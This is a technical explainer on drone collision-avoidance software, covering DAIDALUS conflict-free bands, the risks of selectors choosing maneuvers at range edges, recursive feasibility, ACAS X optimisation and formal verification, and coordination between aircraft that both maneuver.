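Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system, one of which is establishing that the monitor itself can be trusted. Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that runtime checks can protect a system only if engineers can trust the checks. The same applies to a program that enforces membership in B(s), though a program that compares one number with a few intervals should be much easier to verify than a neural network.

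### Why selectors end up at the edge of a range

The proof applies equally to every value in a conflict-free range, but a value near the edge leaves less room for error. Selectors tend to choose values near the edge, though. DAIDALUS's default, the closest conflict-free value, is the edge whenever the ownship is in a conflict band, and a reward for small deviations favours the same choice. Projection also moves proposals to the edge. If a selector in the crossing encounter proposed all speeds between 5 and 15 m/s equally often, projection would move 58 percent of its proposals to exactly 7.5 or 13.3 m/s.

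An ownship that flies east at speed *g* in this encounter passes the intruder at a distance of

100 |g − 10| / √(g² + 100)

At 13.33 m/s, this distance is 20 metres. If the drone reaches only 12.8 m/s, perhaps because of a headwind, the distance falls to about 17 metres and the intruder enters the disc. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the maneuver the drone flew. The table shows the effect of the same error, 0.53 m/s toward the original speed of 10 m/s, at three planned speeds.

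| Planned speed | Planned distance | Speed flown | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s | 20 m | 8.03 m/s | 15.3 m |
| 13.33 m/s | 20 m | 12.8 m/s | 17.2 m |
| 14.17 m/s | 24 m | 13.63 m/s | 21.5 m |

The last speed is the middle of the upper range for a drone with a top speed of 15 m/s. DAIDALUS would suggest slowing down here, although slowing down is more sensitive to the error than speeding up.

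Measurement errors affect choices at the edge of the conflict-free range more than choices in the middle. Suppose noise shifts the computed edge slightly, equally often in either direction, and the program adds no buffer. A selector that always picks the edge will then pick a conflicting speed about half the time, while one that picks the middle may almost never do so. Even if nearly all the values labelled conflict-free are correct, a selector can keep choosing the few that are mislabelled. A guarantee that holds for any selector therefore needs a bound on the errors that ensures every label on the list is correct at once.

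A designer can add a margin by programming the selector to avoid the edges, but this rule is then part of the unverified program. Building the margin into the list is safer. If DAIDALUS computed the ranges for a disc of 25 metres instead of 20, the edges would move to about 6.95 and 14.4 m/s. Even if the selector always picked an edge, the aircraft could then fly 0.53 m/s too fast or too slow and still pass at 20 metres or more.

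The buffered DAIDALUS configurations work this way, which makes it less risky to choose the edge by default. According to NASA's manual, the standard unbuffered configuration should serve only as a reference for an ideal algorithm with perfect information. As with the buffers for sensor errors, a wider margin leaves fewer choices. A drone that can fly between 7 and 14 m/s has two narrow ranges of conflict-free speeds with the 20-metre disc and none with the 25-metre one.

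## Does a series of safe choices make a safe flight?

DAIDALUS recomputes its ranges about once a second, so a selector may choose a maneuver dozens of times in one encounter. Each conflict-free label covers only one maneuver, but the ownship may abandon that maneuver for another when the selector chooses again a second later.

If the selector finds a conflict-free maneuver at every decision, and the predictions hold from each decision to the next, the ownship never loses well clear, no matter how often the selector changes maneuvers. The guarantee fails only when the selector must choose a maneuver and the list is empty.

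The list can become empty because DAIDALUS checks one second further into the flight at each decision, which may reveal that the current maneuver leads to a conflict. By then, the ownship may be in a position where every other maneuver leads to a conflict too.

### Keeping a way out

Control engineers describe the missing property in two ways. An invariant set is a set of states that the aircraft never has to leave: in each of them, at least one maneuver leads to another state in the set. If every state in the set is safe, the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely. Recursive feasibility means that taking a permitted action now never leaves the aircraft without a permitted action at the next decision. To hold for any selector, it has to be true of every maneuver on the list:

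Whenever the aircraft is in a state *s* and flies a maneuver *m* from the list B(s), it reaches its next decision in a state s′ whose list B(s′) contains at least one maneuver.

NASA's proofs about DAIDALUS do not establish this property.

A drone with a limited battery shows the difference between an action that is safe for now and one that keeps a way out. Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, trained a neural network to fly a simulated drone over a grid of cells until it had seen every target area. The drone could recharge at landing zones and had to stay out of no-fly zones. Before each choice, a program masked some of the actions. Theile and colleagues compared three masks:

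- The valid mask removes actions that make no sense, such as taking off while already flying.
- The immediate mask also removes moves into a no-fly zone.
- The invariant mask also removes moves after which the drone could not get back to a landing zone on its remaining charge.

For the last mask, the program calculates in advance how many steps each cell is from a completed landing. Suppose the drone has six steps of charge left. Moving uses one, so it may enter a cell that is five steps from landing but not one that is six steps away. The immediate mask would allow both moves because nothing bad happens in either cell, even though the drone would run out of power before it could land from the second.

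With the invariant mask, the drone never broke a constraint, even during training. With the immediate mask, it completed about 90 to 95 percent of its tasks after 120 million training steps and crashed in the rest. With the valid mask, it crashed in 10 to 20 percent of its tasks and completed none.

Theile and colleagues also penalised crashes in these experiments, but the penalty was not a substitute for the mask. They deducted 5 points for a crash and 0.02 for each step, so 250 steps carried the same penalty as a crash. When they raised the weight of later rewards during training, crashing early became the best strategy for drones that had not yet learned to finish the task.

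The invariant mask was easy to compute because the map was fixed and the battery lost exactly one unit per step. It is harder to compute for an encounter between aircraft, because the available escape routes change as the aircraft move.

### A head-on encounter

Two drones are 200 metres apart at the same altitude and fly straight at each other at 10 m/s. As before, the well-clear volume is a disc 20 metres in radius, and the ownship can change its velocity instantly. It can fly at any speed down to zero. The lookahead time is only 10 seconds.

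If the ownship flies at speed *g*, the gap shrinks by g + 10 metres each second. A speed is conflict-free if the drones are still at least 20 metres apart after 10 seconds:

d − 10(g + 10) ≥ 20

At a distance *d* of 200 metres, this allows speeds of up to 8 m/s. Suppose the selector chooses once a second and always takes the highest conflict-free speed, to lose as little time as possible. The last column of the table gives the smallest turn that would take the ownship safely past the intruder at the speed it is flying at each decision.

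| Time | Distance | Highest conflict-free speed | Smallest turn that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 m | 8.0 m/s | 11.5° |
| 1 s | 182 m | 6.2 m/s | 14.2° |
| 2 s | 166 m | 4.6 m/s | 18.1° |
| 3 s | 151 m | 3.1 m/s | 24.4° |
| 4 s | 138 m | 1.8 m/s | 36° |
| 5 s | 126 m | 0.6 m/s | 70° |
| 6 s | 116 m | None | None |

Every speed was conflict-free when the selector chose it. After six seconds, even stopping would have led to a loss of well clear within the lookahead time. The ownship was by then too slow for a turn to help, since even the best turn would have let the intruder pass within about 7 metres. At the start, a turn of 11.5 degrees would have resolved the encounter.

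In the one horizontal escape that remains, the ownship would speed up to 10 m/s, turn by about 24 degrees one second later, and still pass at 20 metres. But 10 m/s is in the conflict band, so a selector restricted to conflict-free values cannot choose that speed.

The ownship can still maneuver vertically. If the volume were the 5-metre-high cylinder from NASA's learning experiment, the ownship would have about nine seconds to climb or descend 5 metres. It could therefore still avoid a loss of well clear, unless the ground and an altitude limit rule out both directions. But the example shows that a selector can use up its options in two dimensions without ever choosing a value labelled as a conflict.

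Changing speed could not have resolved this encounter. Even if the selector had stopped the drone immediately, it would have run out of conflict-free speeds after eight seconds instead of six. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that, in research on aircraft that can hover, speed changes had limited benefit in the last minute or so before a collision, though they may be more useful earlier.

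### Looking far enough ahead

With a lookahead time of more than 18 seconds, DAIDALUS would have marked every speed as a conflict at the start, and the selector would have had to turn, climb or descend. Davies and Wu used a DAIDALUS configuration that looks 180 seconds ahead, long enough to cover most encounters from beginning to end (*Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, 2018).

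The list would be recursively feasible if the lookahead time always covered the whole encounter, intruders flew straight and the data were exact. A value would then count as conflict-free only if the ownship passed every intruder safely, however long that took. If the selector started a turn and reconsidered a second later, finishing the turn would still be safe, so that option would still be available. The same would hold for any maneuver it switched to. Apart from small errors caused by searching in steps, the list couldn't become empty until an intruder maneuvered or a new one appeared.

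No fixed lookahead time covers every encounter. Two aircraft a nautical mile apart that close at 10 knots take six minutes to meet. A longer lookahead time blocks maneuvers because of conflicts that may never happen, and straight-line predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

It also blocks more than necessary. In the head-on encounter, slowing to 8 m/s for a second was harmless because the ownship could still turn afterwards. A mask like the invariant mask, applied to both speeds and turns, would have permitted the first five choices in the table. At five seconds, the mask would have removed all the speeds and left only turns of about 70 degrees or more.

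### Changing course too often

Balachandran and colleagues warned that an optimising selector might not converge. For example, it could oscillate, switching repeatedly between maneuvers. Even if each switch is safe, the switching can use up time that the ownship needs.

Suppose the drones start 200 metres apart again, but the ownship turns at DAIDALUS's default rate of 3 degrees per second and the lookahead time covers the whole encounter. To pass at 20 metres, the ownship has to start its turn while the drones are at least about 176 metres apart, so it has 1.2 seconds to spare. If the selector chooses left for half a second, right for half a second, and then left again, every choice is conflict-free. But the drones are 180 metres apart when it chooses left again, and if the ownship takes more than 0.2 seconds to respond, it will pass closer than 20 metres.

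Noisy data can cause switching when two options are almost equally good or a conflict is close to the threshold. Davies and Wu ran DAIDALUS on recordings of seven encounters from a 2017 flight test at Edwards Air Force Base, in which a large unmanned aircraft met a small crewed one. In six encounters, DAIDALUS repeatedly dropped its alert and guidance and then restored them.

In those six encounters, the ownship flew 300 feet above the intruder, and the vertical threshold was 450 feet. A minute before the aircraft met, DAIDALUS predicted that the intruder would be outside the threshold if it appeared to be descending at 150 feet per minute. Twenty seconds before, the apparent descent had to be 450 feet per minute, so the guidance became steadier as the aircraft approached each other. The switching disappeared when Davies and Wu used the intruder's own GPS records instead of the noisier surveillance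 data.

A successful maneuver can also cause switching. In the head-on encounter, after the ownship has turned 11.5 degrees and flown for a second, it is on a conflict-free path but only 2 metres to the side of its route. If the software hands control back to the mission at this point, the ownship turns back toward the intruder and the conflict returns. ICAROUS avoids this by also requiring a conflict-free return to the route. In this encounter, the ownship has to stay on its new heading for about ten seconds, until the intruder has passed. Katz and colleagues list automatic return to the flight path, which the pilot handles in crewed aircraft, as work in progress for collision avoidance systems.

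A selector without memory may also repeat itself indefinitely. The drones that Theile and colleagues trained sometimes took off, landed and recharged repeatedly without covering a new target. If a drone returned to exactly the same state and always took the network's highest-scoring action, it repeated the same loop. The invariant mask does not prevent this, because the loop is safe.

On the training maps, such deterministic drones completed 95.5 percent of their tasks, while drones that chose actions at random according to the network's probabilities completed 99.9 percent. Adding a record of recent positions to the input raised the deterministic drones' completion rate to 98.9 percent. Adding a layer of random numbers raised it to 99.7 percent, but the routes were longer. NASA's learned selector receives only the current relative position and velocity, so it has no record of its earlier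 choices.

### Making a choice last

The simplest remedy is for the selector to keep choosing the same maneuver for as long as it remains conflict-free. The selector still picks from the list at every decision, as the guarantee requires. Committing to a maneuver for a fixed time, such as ten seconds, is riskier because the intruder may turn during that time and make the maneuver unsafe.

Hysteresis is a related remedy in which the software requires stronger evidence to change its output than to keep it. For example, it might switch from left to right only if right is better by at least 5 degrees. This prevents small fluctuations from reversing a turn, but it may also delay a needed change.

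NASA's manual for DAIDALUS version 2 describes a persistence setting for the suggested maneuvers, a delay that stabilises recovery maneuvers, and optional hysteresis. DAIDALUS stores the hysteresis information with its cached results and may clear both if a program requests guidance before entering all the traffic for the current second. The bands would still be correct, but the suggested direction might change.

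The guarantee about a single maneuver no longer applies if a persistence setting makes the software keep a value that has since entered a conflict band, because that maneuver is no longer safe.

### Optimising the whole sequence

The designers of ACAS X took the opposite approach to DAIDALUS. They optimised the choice of advisory, taking later advisories into account, and checked the result afterwards. Katz and colleagues explain that the system stores a large table with a score for each advisory in each situation, and issues the advisory with the best score.

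ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, gives vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". A situation consists of the altitude difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns and uses a second table based on distance, directions and horizontal speeds.

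The designers calculate the scores with dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards in time. In standard notation, the score of action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

*R* is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, *P* is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. An action's score therefore assumes the best choice at every later decision. An advisory that leaves the aircraft with no safe maneuver later gets a low score, even if the next few seconds are safe.

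The model also assumes that the intruder accelerates at random and that the pilot responds after a random delay. If the sensor readings fit several possible positions, ACAS X averages the scores over them.

A collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one. Because the table includes the previous advisory, these penalties discourage oscillation, but they also weigh safety against other aims. If the penalty were 10,000 points for a collision and 1 for an advisory (invented figures), the table would not select an advisory that reduced the risk of collision by less than 1 in 10,000. The designers spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments to find an acceptable balance.

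In some states, the best action is to issue no advisory even though a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the table can also favour waiting until it is clearer which will end up higher.

In the flight tests that Davies and Wu examined, an early version of ACAS Xu kept its alerts steady on the same noisy data that interrupted DAIDALUS's alerts. But in one encounter, in which the ownship flew straight past without following the guidance, ACAS Xu first advised a 20-degree left turn, increased it to 42 degrees, and then reversed to a 48-degree right turn. DAIDALUS recommended a right turn throughout.

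Davies and Wu suggest that left and right scored almost equally at first, and that strengthening the left turn then scored better than reversing it until the left turn was no longer feasible. If so, the penalty for reversals delayed the change of direction but did not prevent it. In another encounter, ACAS Xu blocked turns in both directions for about 15 seconds without recommending a heading. The software was still in development, and seven encounters are too few to compare how often either system fails.

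### Safe and "safeable" advisories

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the optimised table against a mathematical proof. The table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, too many to verify directly, so they worked out the situations in which following each advisory prevents a near mid-air collision. They proved these safe regions correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera X and then looked up which advisory ACAS X gave there.

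A safe region covers every way of following the advisory. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot may climb faster or accelerate harder than required. Jeannin and colleagues therefore use the weakest permitted response to mark the boundary. With the vertical speed *v*, the target *v_lo* and the minimum acceleration *a_lo*, the ownship's height gain after *t* seconds is at least

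- a_lo t²/2 + vt until it reaches the target speed, and
- v_lo t − (v_lo − v)² / (2a_lo) afterwards.

The intruder is safe below this path if it is more than 100 feet lower whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally. At the usual minimum acceleration of a quarter of gravity, an ownship in level flight at the intruder's altitude needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above it.

But pilots need time to react, so the model allows a five-second delay, during which the pilot may accelerate the wrong way. If that acceleration can reach 0.5 g, the ownship may need about 45 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder. Proving safety in the worst case can therefore require far more room than a normal response would.

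The designers of ACAS X told Jeannin and colleagues that this standard was too strict. Early in an encounter, ACAS X often gives a mild advisory such as "do not climb", which prevents a collision for a few seconds but might not if the pilot followed it forever. That is acceptable if a stronger advisory can still prevent the collision later.

Jeannin and colleagues also verified regions that guarantee safety for a limited time, but they call flying with only this guarantee "inherently unsafe" and use the regions only as a building block. Conflict-free ranges also guarantee safety for only a limited time.

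They therefore define an advisory as safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test this, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the ownship could have flown by the time of the next advisory. They then check whether the strongest advisory in the same direction would still avoid the intruder from the lowest path, and whether the strongest reversal would avoid it from the highest. The advisory passes only if at least one of these would avoid the intruder.

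Jeannin and colleagues proved that there is no near mid-air collision as long as every advisory is safeable. The theorem does not cover a flight in which no advisory is safeable. They expected that another safeable advisory would always exist, but they had not formally proved this property, called recursive feasibility, even though their proof was designed to deal with sequences.

Comparing the regions with the table revealed situations in which ACAS X gave an advisory that conflicted with the safety theorem. In each one, the model permits at least one flight path that ends in a near mid-air collision. The comparison doesn't measure how likely that path is, and some early results were false alarms because a later advisory would have fixed the problem. But it gave the designers specific cases to examine, which an average score over millions of simulated encounters might have hidden.

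Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces this assumption with a two-player game. In each round, the system issues an advisory, the ownship chooses an acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own within set limits. Cleaveland and colleagues proved conditions under which the ownship has a winning strategy, meaning it can avoid a collision whatever the intruder does within those limits. Their most complex model combines a maneuvering intruder with a second advisory that corrects the first.

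A winning strategy guarantees that a suitable maneuver exists at each step, but the ownship still has to choose it. For a learned selector, this guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that every maneuver on a list is acceptable.

### What a similar proof for bands would need

To extend the DAIDALUS guarantee from one maneuver to a whole flight for any selector, engineers would have to prove several things about the list and the program that enforces it:

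1. They need a set of recoverable states. In the simplest version, at least one maneuver in one dimension takes the ownship safely past every intruder.
2. The program must remove any maneuver that could take the ownship out of this set before the next decision, including delays in choosing and responding.
3. Every recoverable state must have at least one maneuver left after this filtering.
4. The flight must start in a recoverable state, and the sensors must detect each new intruder while the ownship is still in one.
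5. The set must take account of geofences, obstacles and the return to the route, since a maneuver that leads across a boundary is not a way out.

The first three would have prevented the outcome in the head-on example, but the calculation is harder for real aircraft. The ownship turns gradually, may switch from one dimension to another partway through a maneuver, and may have to avoid several intruders.

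It may be possible to automate some of the geometry. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* describes a method that takes a convex shape and a known path made of several pieces, and generates a formula for the safe region and a proof. A DAIDALUS maneuver also consists of pieces, a gradual change followed by straight flight, but the method would have to handle the curve that a turn traces relative to a moving intruder.

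Engineers could instead verify one particular network. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* considers a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units that controls an aircraft's vertical acceleration while an intruder tries to intercept it. The method uses the same idea of safeable states, sorting states by whether the aircraft can still avoid the intruder. With such a proof, engineers could accept a network that makes good choices from a list containing bad ones. But the proof would apply only to that network, and they would have to repeat it whenever retraining changed the weights.

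## What if the other aircraft also maneuvers?

DAIDALUS computes the ownship's options by assuming that every other aircraft will fly straight. If the intruder carries the same software, its copy assumes that the ownship will fly straight, and both assumptions are wrong once both aircraft maneuver.

### Two safe maneuvers that end in a collision

In the crossing encounter, both drones fly at 10 m/s and are ten seconds from the point where their paths cross. If only one of them speeds up to 14 m/s, they pass safely, 23 metres apart. If both do, they reach the crossing point together after 7.1 seconds and collide, about three seconds sooner than if neither had reacted. Turns can also conflict. A 17-degree left turn by the ownship or a 17-degree right turn by the intruder is safe alone, but the two together cause a collision.

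The clash occurs only if both drones maneuver at almost the same moment. If the ownship speeds up a second earlier, the intruder's software detects the new speed and finds no conflict, so the intruder doesn't need to maneuver. Even if both act at once, DAIDALUS reports the new conflict a second later, and they can maneuver again. But if they follow the same rule, their maneuvers may clash again.

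The table shows what happens if both drones choose the closest conflict-free speed once a second, which is DAIDALUS's default rule within a dimension. They can fly at 5 to 15 m/s and change speed instantly, and the lookahead time covers the whole encounter.

| Time | Distance apart | Speed both choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 141 m | 7.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 131 m | 5.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 123 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 3 s | 112 m | 5.3 m/s |
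| 4 s | 105 m | 7.9 m/s |
| 5 s | 94 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 6 s | 86 m | 8.2 m/s |
| 7 s | 75 m | 14.5 m/s |
| 8 s | 54 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 9 s | 46 m | None left |

After nine seconds, the ownship would have to climb, descend, or turn more than 52 degrees, and the turn would work only if the intruder did not mirror it. Drones that can hover would avoid the collision, but they would slow each other almost to a stop about 105 metres apart.

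The rule fails like this only when the encounter is nearly symmetrical. If the ownship is more than about 4 metres ahead of the intruder on the way to the crossing point, its smallest change is to speed up, while the intruder's is still to slow down, so the two maneuvers are compatible. At these speeds, the drones are in conflict whenever the lead is less than about 28 metres. If all leads were equally likely, the drones' first choices would therefore be incompatible in roughly one conflict in seven.

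### Coordination without messages

Narkawicz and Muñoz (2011), in *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*, studied how two aircraft can choose compatible maneuvers without negotiating. Each needs only the position and velocity that the other broadcasts. Before maneuvering, it calculates the relative velocity *v′* that would result if it alone maneuvered, and checks that

s · v′ ≥ ε R (s · v′⊥), where R = √(s² − D²) / D

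As before, *s* is the relative position and *D* the radius of the disc. The vector v′⊥ is *v′* rotated 90 degrees to the right, and ε is either 1 or −1.

Two lines from the ownship's position are tangent to the intruder's disc, one on each side. The criterion uses the line to the left of the disc when ε = 1 and the line to the right when ε = −1, and requires *v′* to point along that line or away from the disc. A maneuver that passes this check is also conflict-free if the other aircraft does not maneuver.

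In the crossing encounter, *R* is 7. For instant changes and turns of up to 90 degrees, the criterion allows these maneuvers:

| | Ownship passes ahead (ε = 1) | Intruder passes ahead (ε = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship's speed | 13.3 m/s or more | 7.5 m/s or less |
| Ownship's turn | Left by 16.3° or more | Right by 16.3° or more |
| Intruder's speed | 7.5 m/s or less | 13.3 m/s or more |
| Intruder's turn | Left by 16.3° or more | Right by 16.3° or more |

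Any ownship maneuver is compatible with any intruder maneuver in the same column. Both aircraft may turn left or both may turn right, but if both change speed, one has to speed up and the other slow down. The columns also explain why two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe when a single aircraft combines them. Turning right while speeding up, which failed in an earlier example, mixes maneuvers from different columns.

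Narkawicz and Muñoz proved in PVS that if two aircraft are in conflict and both apply the criterion with the same ε, their combined maneuvers are conflict-free. The reason is visible in a simple identity. If v_o and v_i are the current velocities and the primes mark the new ones, the new relative velocity is

v_o′ − v_i′ = (v_o′ − v_i) + (v_o − v_i′) − (v_o − v_i)

The first two terms point to the permitted side of the line, because each aircraft has checked its own maneuver. The last term is the current relative velocity, which leads to a conflict and so points to the wrong side. Subtracting it therefore adds a vector that points to the permitted side. Since all three vectors being added point to that side, their sum does too. For example, if the ownship speeds up to 14 m/s and the intruder slows to 7 m/s, the sum is (14, −10) + (10, −7) − (10, −10) = (14, −7), and the drones pass 45 metres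 apart.

### Choosing the same side

The theorem requires both aircraft to use the same ε. They can agree by keeping the side on which they would already pass, which is given by the sign of s · v⊥, where *v* is the current relative velocity. Both aircraft get the same sign because changing viewpoint reverses both *s* and *v*. On a direct collision course the product is zero. Narkawicz and Muñoz define the sign of zero as positive, and using that definition here would settle the tie by having the intruder pass ahead.

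Measurement errors can undo this agreement. Suppose the ownship measures the intruder's position one metre too far south, and the intruder measures the ownship's position one metre too far west. Each then predicts that it will reach the crossing point first, so both speed up to pass ahead. This can happen only when the predicted miss distance is smaller than the measurement errors, but those are the encounters in which the aircraft would come closest if neither maneuvered.

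The proof has other limits:

- It covers two aircraft that are already in conflict. It does not cover a pair that would have passed safely until both maneuvered for some other reason.
- The aircraft change velocity instantly and then fly straight. At DAIDALUS's default turn rate, the ownship's right turn in the table would fail, because the drones would lose well clear partway through it.
- The protected zone is a disc or cylinder with no time condition, and the aircraft must still be outside it.

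For aircraft that are already too close, Narkawicz and Muñoz proved similar results about two other goals: making the distance grow immediately and increasing the distance at closest approach.

If both aircraft maneuver vertically, one must climb and the other descend. If one maneuvers horizontally and the other vertically, their maneuvers are not necessarily coordinated, even if each satisfies its own criterion. Narkawicz and Muñoz solve this by placing an extra condition on the vertical maneuver. A pure climb or descent meets it, but a climb combined with a turn toward the wrong side may not.

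The aircraft can run different algorithms and still be coordinated, provided that each algorithm's output satisfies the criterion. Running the same algorithm does not guarantee coordination. Narkawicz and Muñoz show that Modified Voltage Potential, a method from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, is coordinated with two other algorithms for choosing a track but not with itself.

### Does DAIDALUS coordinate its ranges?

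NASA's manuals for versions 1 and 2 of DAIDALUS list no coordination criterion among the settings, though the code may contain one that the manuals leave out. Muñoz and colleagues say they designed the recovery bands not to conflict with the climb and descend instructions of systems such as TCAS II.

As documented, a conflict-free range may therefore contain maneuvers from both columns, and choosing freely among them can break coordination. DAIDALUS's suggested value does not prevent this. With instant changes, the suggested value lies at the edge of the range, so its relative path just touches the disc. Narkawicz and Muñoz proved that such maneuvers satisfy the criterion, but again only for one value of ε. When both drones slow to 7.5 m/s, the ownship's maneuver is from the right-hand column and the intruder's is from the left.

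A program could use the criterion to filter the list before passing it to the selector. Any choice from the shorter list would then be compatible with any choice by another aircraft that did the same. But the aircraft would have fewer options. Suppose the ownship has to let the intruder pass, turns at the default rate and cannot fly slower than 8 m/s. The criterion rules out speeding up or turning left, and the ownship cannot slow down enough or turn right in time, so it has to climb or descend. Narkawicz and Muñoz proved that no looser horizontal criterion of the same kind guarantees coordination, unless it also depends on how fast the aircraft are currently closing.

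### Right-of-way rules

Right-of-way rules determine which aircraft should maneuver. Under the US rules, when two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the other's right has the right of way. In the crossing encounter, the intruder has the right of way. If the ownship slows down or turns right to pass behind the intruder, and the intruder holds its course, the straight-line prediction is correct. Wang and colleagues found in simulations that turning toward the side from which the intruder approaches is usually also more efficient, but their simulated intruder never maneuvered.

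When two aircraft meet head-on, the rules require both pilots to turn right. This puts them in the same column, and Narkawicz and Muñoz use the right-turn rule as an example of a decision rule based only on geometry.

Right-of-way rules constrain software less than they appear to. The ownship is allowed to pass ahead of an aircraft with the right of way if it stays well clear, and DAIDALUS predicts that it will stay well clear at every conflict-free value. A drone that speeds up to 13.3 m/s and crosses 20 metres in front of the intruder could therefore count as compliant under its own settings. If the intruder's software does not rely on the ownship to give way, the intruder may speed up too. The rule can coordinate the drones only if their software uses it to restrict the list of conflict-free values, so that the ownship passes behind even where passing ahead would be conflict-free.

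### Exchanging plans

Aircraft can also tell each other what they intend to do. TCAS II units on two airliners exchange messages so that the aircraft do not both climb or both descend. ICAROUS includes a protocol that lets aircraft merging at an intersection coordinate a schedule for passing through it. In the crossing encounter, a schedule would need to separate the arrivals by only about 2.8 seconds if both drones flew at 10 m/s.

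*Parametric Study of Federated Conflict Resolution for UAM Operations* (Xue and Kowalski, 2021) combines data exchange with rules of the road for urban air mobility (flights over cities by air taxis and similar aircraft). Its method resolves conflicts by changing speed. The study varies the lookahead time, the interval between updates, the largest permitted speed reduction, the traffic flow and the crossing angle, and also examines uncertain departure times.

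*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) coordinates whole trajectories. It gives one aircraft a priority trajectory, for example because that aircraft has lost its engine and must glide to a landing site. If the trajectory conflicts with other traffic, the software keeps it unchanged and instructs the other aircraft to move away. It selects these instructions by fixed rules, within each aircraft's performance limits, and checks that they do not cause new conflicts. The surrounding aircraft therefore don't have to guess how the priority aircraft will react to them.

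The tests used recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., in more than 900 simulated forced landings. The software found feasible instructions for all 575 conflicts in at most 5.7 seconds, which includes one second for sending data both ways but not a pilot's reaction time. Of the instructions, 93.5 percent met the 35-second time threshold from DO-365. The results apply only to cooperative aircraft that share their plans and follow instructions, so they do not cover an intruder without a transponder.

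### Choosing among several intruders

The criterion applies to pairs, but an aircraft can check a maneuver against each aircraft it conflicts with. Suppose a third drone comes from the north and would reach the crossing point at the same moment as the other two. If all three turn right by 20 degrees, every pair satisfies the criterion, and the closest pairs pass 48 metres apart.

However, such a maneuver may not exist. If the chosen sides required the ownship to pass ahead of both other drones without turning, it would have to fly at 13.3 m/s or more, which is impossible for a drone with a top speed of 13 m/s.

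DAIDALUS computes its ranges against all tracked aircraft, so a selector that observes only one intruder, as NASA's learned selector does, can still pick a value that is conflict-free for all of them.

The selector may still choose a maneuver type with no safe value because of information its inputs leave out. Suppose the ownship in the crossing encounter can fly at 6 to 13 m/s. With one intruder, it can safely slow to between 6 and 7.5 m/s. Suppose a second northbound drone then follows 33 metres behind the first. If the ownship slows to 7.5 m/s to let the first drone pass, it reaches the crossing point at the same time as the second. Together, the two drones block all speeds between about 5.8 and 13.3 m/s, which covers the ownship's entire range. The selector's six inputs are the same as before, so it may still select a speed change. The filter described earlier would prevent this choice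 by removing maneuver types that have no conflict-free value.

The filter doesn't help with efficiency. Suppose two drones hover at (100, −50) and (100, 50), on either side of the ownship's route. They don't affect its choice of speed, but they increase the smallest safe turn from 16.3 to 36.9 degrees. After flying 100 metres east, the ownship would be 29 metres off its route with the smaller turn and 75 metres off with the larger one. A selector that observes only the crossing drone may choose the turn based on the shorter detour. If it received the bands, or just the suggested value in each dimension, it could compare the maneuvers the ownship would actually have to fly.

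### Copies of the same learned selector

In NASA's 2019 experiment, only the ownship had a learned selector, so the results do not show how two aircraft with the same selector would interact. The reported preferences, combined with DAIDALUS's rule for choosing a value, suggest that the outcome would depend on the encounter.

In a right-angle crossing on a direct collision course, the network selected a speed change. If both drones' copies of the network did this, DAIDALUS would suggest 7.5 m/s to each drone, and they would remain on a collision course. The network could not resolve this by itself because its single speed output cannot specify whether to speed up or slow down.

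When the drones approached each other almost head-on and were on course for a direct hit, the network tended to change altitude or vertical speed. If both drones climbed 5 metres, they would still be at the same altitude. A small initial altitude difference would help, because the smallest change would then take the higher drone up and the lower one down. When the drones would have passed more than 15 metres apart, the network tended to turn. Identical choices can work well here, because two drones that both turn right move apart.

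However, two copies might not make the same choice. The network's inputs seem to depend on the direction of flight, so in the crossing encounter, the copy on the northbound drone could receive inputs unlike those in training, which would make its choice hard to predict.

Engineers could train the copies against each other, with separate outputs for speeding up and slowing down. The copies might then learn a convention, such as giving way to traffic from the right, but separately trained fleets could learn opposite conventions. Tekaslan and colleagues argue that learned methods for their coordination problem would need training across many encounter geometries, vehicle types and operating constraints, and would be hard to certify. If all the aircraft applied a shared criterion to the list before their selectors chose, and agreed on the side, they would not have to rely on a learned convention.

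## What have experiments with learned and optimised selectors shown?

NASA's 2019 network chose among maneuvers that DAIDALUS had computed. In the later experiments described here, no verified program limits the choice, so a simulated collision may come from a maneuver that a verified list would have excluded. The results are still useful because a selector choosing from a verified list faces many of the same decisions.

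### Choosing a direction when the intruder is close

Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, compared two fixed rules for Amazon's delivery drones. If an aircraft doesn't broadcast its position, these drones can reliably detect it only within a kilometre, which leaves seconds to react. The drone therefore makes a single preset maneuver. It moves 30 metres away from its route, flies parallel to it, and starts to return 20 seconds after the maneuver began. Its forward speed stays the same, so the selector only has to pick a direction: up, down, left, right or anything in between.

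The first rule steers directly away from the point where the software predicts the intruder will pass. The second steers at right angles to the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight, because errors in the intruder's predicted position lie mostly in that plane. They lie there because a camera measures the direction to another aircraft accurately but its distance poorly.

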